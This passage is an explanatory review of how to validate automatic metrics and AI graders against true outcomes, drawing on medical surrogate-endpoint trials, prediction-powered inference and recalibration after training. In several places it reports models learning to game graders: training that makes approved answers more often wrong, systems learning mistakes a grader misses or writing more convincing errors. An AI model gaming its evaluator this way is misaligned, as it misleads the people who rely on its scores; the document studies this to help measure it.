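The program tends to keep a label if the model can predict it from the other labels. Marking every claim as true would also make the labels perfectly predictable. Resolving contradictions prevents this when the set contains both a claim and its opposite, because the program won't mark both as true.

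*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that internal coherence maximization and other methods, including debate between models, have matched ordinary fine-tuning on true labels. This is strong evidence that a model can contain more knowledge than its direct answers show. The paper describes the whole process as semi-supervised because the model starts with what it learned from a huge body of human text. Coherence can bring out that knowledge, but it doesn't protect against a misconception that fits well with everything else the model has learned.

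### Remedies for collapse

Several methods from 2026 try to keep the gains of majority-vote training without the collapse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces TTRL-Guard, which tracks how dominant the leading answer to each problem is and how often it has recently changed. The method is meant to detect when the correct answer has disappeared from the votes and to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reviews this and similar methods, including one that ignores uncertain majorities, and notes that their rewards still depend on the model's own answers. These methods may not distinguish a confident error from a confident correct answer.

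Another approach is to check answers with external tools, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't necessarily become the training target.

Other models can also provide the votes. Liu had a model write eight solutions to each of 6,000 school mathematics problems, then trained it on the solutions whose answers matched a chosen target. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 in percentage points.

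| Source of the target answer | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own majority | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Majority of three other models | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| True answers | 5.5 | 10.5 |

Other models' votes helped the smaller model much more than its own did, but made no clear difference for the larger one, whose own majority vote was probably more reliable. Liu ran each version only once, so differences of a point or less mean little. Liu also selected solutions from the original model and trained on them once, so the model had no chance to adapt to the votes. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a panel's agreement would remain a good reward through hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, during which the model could learn which mistakes the panel shares.

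## Testing a metric against a sample of true outcomes

When models share a mistake, finding it requires comparing their answers with the truth. Medical researchers have long made similar comparisons because their trials often use surrogate endpoints in place of outcomes, such as death, that are rare or take years to occur.

### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppress those heartbeats to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by randomly giving either a drug or a placebo to patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs could suppress. Journal Watch (1991), a medical newsletter, reported the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%),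 compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

Irregular heartbeats predicted which patients were at risk, but a drug's success in suppressing them did not predict its effect on that risk. Suppose 10% of patients with frequent irregular heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of patients without them. If the heartbeats cause the extra deaths, a drug that stops them and does nothing else will reduce the death rate to 4%. If they are only a sign of a damaged heart, the rate will stay at 10%. If the drug also kills some patients in another way, the rate may rise above 10%. The correlation among untreated patients is the same in all three cases. A metric therefore has to predict the effects of interventions as well as patients' outcomes.

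*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a further problem in a trial of another heart-rhythm drug, lorcainide. Six weeks into the trial, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still being measured had severe irregular rhythms, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the original 48 lorcainide patients had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The researchers could measure heartbeats only in living patients who were still taking part, so the metric excluded any patient the drug killed. A satisfaction survey has the same weakness if it reaches only current users.

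Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a surrogate for the true outcome if a valid test of whether the treatments differ on the measurement is also a valid test of whether they differ on the outcome. In practice, this requires that the measurement says something about the outcome and that, once we know the measurement, the treatment tells us nothing more:

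P(V | M, treatment) = P(V | M).

The condition fails if a treatment affects the outcome in a way the measurement doesn't capture. A surrogate can also meet the condition for some treatments but not for others. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease in comparisons of blood-pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one in comparisons of drugs that lower cholesterol.

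Even a sensible surrogate can be hard to define. A trial of breast cancer screening could count advanced cancers instead of deaths, but, as Prentice observes, the definition of "advanced" would have to meet two conflicting requirements. It would have to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying from the disease, yet narrow enough that, among women with advanced cancer, screening made no further difference to survival.

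Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify and are equivalent to his definition only for outcomes with two values, such as alive or dead. Checking the criteria requires a trial that measures both M and V, and a small trial can easily miss an effect that bypasses the measurement.

For a learning system, the treatment is a new version of the system. Developers can take answers with the same score from the old and new versions and check whether they are equally good. They may not be. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training made approved answers more likely to be wrong.

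### Outcomes that take years

Susan Athey and colleagues proposed the surrogate index in 2019 for outcomes that arrive too late to guide a decision. It combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe it as learning the expected outcome from cheap measurements S and background information X,

f(S, X) ≈ E[V | S, X],

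and then using f in place of the outcome.

Suppose a subscription service wants to know whether a new version will keep more people for a year. In its old records, 80% of people who used the service every week in their first month stayed for a year, compared with 40% of everyone else. The company tests the new version on random users for a month, and the share of weekly users rises from 50% to 60%. The index then predicts, eleven months before the company could measure the result directly, that the share who stay for a year will rise from 60% to 64%.

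The prediction depends on three assumptions. First, the two groups of users must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, the new version must affect retention only through the early measurements, which is Prentice's condition applied to all of them together. This would fail if the new version also made it harder to cancel. Third, the early measurements must predict the outcome for today's users as they did for users in the old records, which they might not if a rival service had opened since.

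Adding measurements, such as complaints or the types of task people attempt, makes the second assumption more plausible because it leaves fewer ways to affect the outcome that the index doesn't capture. But early data can't confirm the assumption, so the company has to follow some of the users for the full year and compare their behaviour with the prediction.

### Gold labels, known pairs and degradations

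Thomas and colleagues describe several ways to test the evaluation of a search engine or assistant, each of which can detect different faults. The most direct way is to compare the metric with gold labels. This can reveal errors that nobody thought to look for, but only in the kinds of use the sample covers. If one request in 1,000 is about drug doses, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing none. Thomas and colleagues advise developers to check that the sample represents the system's real users, tasks and responses, since experts and novices may judge the same answer differently.

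Judging which of two results is better is often easier than judging how good either one is. If a news search should always show the latest version of a story, the newer of two versions is better by definition, and developers can generate any number of such pairs without asking anyone to rate them. A valid metric should give the newer version the higher score. This test works only when the rule defines quality. For a subjective quality such as relevance, developers who construct a pair are making an informed guess about which result is better, and a good metric may score the pair the other way.

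Developers can also test a metric by deliberately making a working system worse. Thomas and colleagues degraded the spelling correction, synonym handling and click data in web search to see whether their relevance labels reflected the damage. In an assistant that answers from documents, they removed sources and changed the style of the text. Because developers control the amount of damage, they can also measure how sensitive the metric is. For instance, they can add delays of different lengths and see whether the metric falls steadily or only after some threshold. The test uses the current system, so it doesn't go out of date as quickly as a set of old labels.

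Deliberately degrading a system's results tests the metric only on results worse than today's, so it can miss flaws in the metric that matter when the system is being optimised. For example, a metric that falls when developers remove an answer's sources might still rise when the assistant adds irrelevant ones. The test also covers only the kinds of damage that developers think of.

The fourth test uses past experiments whose effects are already known. Pavel Dmitriev and Xian Wu collected A/B tests run at Bing, including typical changes, experiments run only to learn about users, and versions with known bugs. For each experiment, the original experimenter and evaluation experts examined many kinds of data, including user studies and direct feedback, and decided whether the change had been good or bad for searchers overall. A new metric should separate the good changes from the bad. A collection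 that included the Bing bug would show that queries per user is a misleading metric.

Of the four, this test comes closest to what CAST measured, because it checks whether the metric predicts the effects of real interventions. But collections of labeled experiments are small. If a metric is correct on 18 of 20 experiments, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. The labels may also be partly circular if the experts used the metric under test, or a similar one, to judge the experiments. And a metric that worked for changes to a list of links may not work for changes to a chatbot.

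### Choosing an agreement statistic

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which the metric matches the gold label. This share can mislead when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose an automatic grader marks an assistant's answers as right or wrong, and people check 400 of them by hand.

| | Truly right | Truly wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 80% | 10% | 90% |
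| Grader fails | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Total | 82% | 18% | 100% |

The grader agrees with the checkers on 88% of the answers. But a program that passed everything would agree on 82%, so 88% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the grader passed 90% of answers at random, it would agree with the checkers 75.6% of the time (0.90 × 0.82 + 0.10 × 0.18). Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the grader covers:

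κ = (0.88 − 0.756) / (1 − 0.756) = 0.51.

The program that passes everything gets a kappa of 0.

Thomas and colleagues recommend different statistics for different data, and report that nobody in search engine research seems to have studied which statistic to use.

| Data | Suitable statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Categories, such as right and wrong | Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance |
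| Numerical scores | Mean absolute error | Average size of the errors |
| Labels with gaps or rare categories | Krippendorff's alpha | Agreement beyond chance, on several types of scale |
| Better and worse results | Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a better result scores above a worse one |
| Rankings of systems | Rank-biased overlap | Similarity of two rankings, mainly near the top |

Researchers usually compare rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same or opposite order. It treats a swap of the two best systems like a swap of the two worst and ignores how far apart the systems are, so it is a poor choice for a developer who only wants to find the best one. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft use pairs to test metrics meant for experiments, and accuracy on single results to test metrics meant for finding faults.

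A judge with high agreement can still rank systems incorrectly. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with an agreement rate of r can misstate a system's score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. In the example, the grader could have been off by 12 percentage points, and it was off by 8. If the judge overrates one system and underrates another, it can reverse their order whenever their true scores differ by less than 2(1 − r). If two systems' true scores are 2 percentage points apart, a developer who knows only the agreement rates needs both rates to be above 99% to be certain of the ranking.

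The errors are rarely that unfavourable, but Dorner and colleagues found that judges that seemed accurate still badly distorted rankings. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When they used its answers as the key to grade ten leading models, the models' order changed considerably.

### Correcting a metric with a few true labels

A developer who has gold labels for 400 answers and automatic grades for thousands can use both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method that starts with the average automatic grade and subtracts the average error found in the labelled sample:

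estimate = (average M over N unlabelled answers) − (average of M − V over n labelled answers).

Suppose the same grader passes 90% of another 10,000 answers. It also passed 90% of the 400 answers that people checked, but only 82% of those 400 were right, so it overstated the success rate by 8 percentage points. Subtracting those 8 points from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 82% for the 10,000 answers.

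This estimate equals the hand-checked result only because the grader passed the same share of both samples. If the 400 had happened to be slightly easy, the grader might have passed 92% of them, with 83% actually correct. The estimate would then still be 90% − 9%, or 81%, because the large sample corrects for luck in the small one.

The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample, is

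√(variance of (M − V) / n + variance of M / N).

M − V is 1 for the 10% of answers that the grader wrongly passed, −1 for the 2% it wrongly failed, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.12 − 0.08², or 0.1136. The variance of M is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The standard error is therefore

√(0.1136/400 + 0.09/10,000) = 0.017.

With the hand checks alone, the standard error would be √(0.82 × 0.18/400), or 0.019. Using the grades as well gives a small improvement, equivalent to about 100 more hand checks. Treating the grades as true would give a standard error of 0.003 and a 95% confidence interval of 89.4% to 90.6%, but the true figure is probably near 82%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the same mistake in study planning, where researchers who treat predictions as gold labels overestimate how precise the study will be and collect too few labels.

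A very poor metric can make the basic method worse than hand checks alone. If the grader tossed a coin for each answer, the standard error would rise to 0.032. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the automatic grades by a weight estimated from the data. For the coin-tossing grader, the best weight is zero, so the method uses only the hand checks. For the grader in the example, it is about 0.66, which reduces the standard error slightly further, to 0.016.

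According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), the share of labels saved is the square of the correlation between M and V, given the best weight and a very large unlabelled sample. The correlation in the example is 0.54, so the grader saves about 29% of the labels. When developers compare two versions, the relevant correlation is between the differences in M and the differences in V on the same question. Both versions should answer the same questions where possible, because using separate questions raised the average variance of the corrected comparison by 11% to 167% in six sets of translation data.

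In their experiments, confidence intervals based only on GEMBA, a metric that uses a language model to rate translations, contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time, when they should have done so 95% of the time. After correction with human labels, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone. With very few labels, however, the standard test can declare a difference too often. In that case, Gao, Sicilia and Shi suggest a permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly reversing the differences between the two systems.

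Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of this kind can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The proof covers right-or-wrong grades, and a slightly weaker version holds for continuous scores. A strong model's answers are mostly right, so when a weaker judge marks one wrong, the judge is often mistaken. In their experiments, larger reductions occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones. These methods therefore save developers the fewest labels on leading models, which are the ones they most want to test.

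The method corrects an average but does not change the individual grades. If the developer keeps training the system on those grades, the system will still get a full reward for every answer the grader wrongly passes.

### Testing again after optimisation

The basic method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source. Optimisation breaks this assumption if developers keep using an old correction. Suppose they train the assistant until the grader passes 97% of its answers. Subtracting the old error of 8 points gives 89%, an apparent gain of 7 points. They then check 400 of the new answers by hand and find that 80% are right. The grader's error has grown to 17 points, and there is no sign that the assistant has improved. The old correction is no longer accurate because the assistant has learned to make more of the mistakes that the grader misses.

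A judge can become less accurate even if nobody optimises against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, using solutions from older, weaker models, then tested them on solutions from newer, stronger ones. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all nine combinations of three judge models and three training methods. Judges trained on the newer solutions did better on them in every case, by up to 7.6 points. The newer models had not been trained against these judges, so a system that had been could cause a larger drop.

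Landesberg and Narayan make the repeated check routine by first fitting the relationship between a cheap judge's scores and the true labels on one version of a system. For each new version, period or group of users, they collect a small new set of true labels and test whether the average of V − f(S, X) is still zero. If it isn't, they refit the relationship or decline to report a figure. In a test on 4,961 chatbot prompts, the relationship held for three new versions but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose answers were much worse than their scores predicted. The "true" labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows only that the routine can keep a cheap judge calibrated to an expensive one, which may also make errors.

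Passing such a check is weak evidence if the sample is small. With 100 new labels and a grader like the one in the example, the check would miss a shift of 6 or 7 percentage points about half the time. The average error can also be zero because errors cancel out, for example if the metric now overrates answers for novices and underrates answers for experts.

Developers must also avoid using the new labels to train or select the system. If they test 20 equally good versions on separate samples of 400 answers and keep the one with the best result, that version will look about 3.6 points better than it is, purely by luck. They can remove this bias by testing the chosen version on a fresh sample.

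### When gold labels are unreliable

The checkers make mistakes too, and even random mistakes can bias an estimate. Suppose they mislabel 5% of right answers as wrong and 5% of wrong answers as right. If they mark 82% of answers as right, the true share is

(0.82 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 0.856.

More of the errors are on right answers because there are more right answers than wrong ones. To use this correction, developers need to know the checkers' error rates, which they can estimate by asking better-qualified people to spend more time examining a random subset. If the error rates are the same for two versions of a system, the measured difference between the versions will be 10% too small but in the right direction. If one version has learned to write more convincing mistakes, the error rates will differ and the worse version can score higher.

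Having two people label the same answers separately reveals some of the random error, but not mistakes they both make. Thomas and colleagues therefore recommend reading individual cases, including those where the metric and the label agree. They describe a study by Marwah Alaofi and others in which language models judged search results and the overall agreement looked reasonable. The researchers had to read the disagreements to discover that a document could fool the models by repeating words from the query.

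Reviewing only the disagreements makes the grader look better than it is. In the sample of 400, the grader and the checkers disagree on 48 answers. If experts re-examine only those, every label they change will then match the grader's verdict. The experts should also examine a random selection of the other 352, without seeing either verdict.

More careful labelling doesn't help if the label records the wrong thing. In *Burying the Lead*, Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten papers on software that uses the text of health records to support doctors' decisions. For each paper, they described the ideal label, including what it should measure and who should assign it, and compared it with the label the developers had used. Where the two did not match, the developers had chosen the label because the data were available. Developers can make the same comparison before they collect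 any labels, when the plan is still easy to change.

A correctly recorded outcome can also mislead if the system's decision changed it. Guerdan and colleagues point out that predictions often lead to actions such as medical treatment. If a program correctly warns that a patient is in danger and the doctors save the patient, the record shows a warning followed by a good outcome, which looks like a false alarm. No label on that patient can show what would have happened without the warning. As with an agent's stored memories, the best substitute for that missing outcome is to withhold some warnings at random, where that is safe.

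If no available label is fully trustworthy, developers can use several that are wrong for different reasons. Thomas and colleagues suggest combining assessors' labels with clicks to judge search results, or combining the language of a conversation with data on whether the user copied the answer. A change that improves most of these measures is more likely to be a real improvement if their errors are independent and the system has not been trained on all of them.
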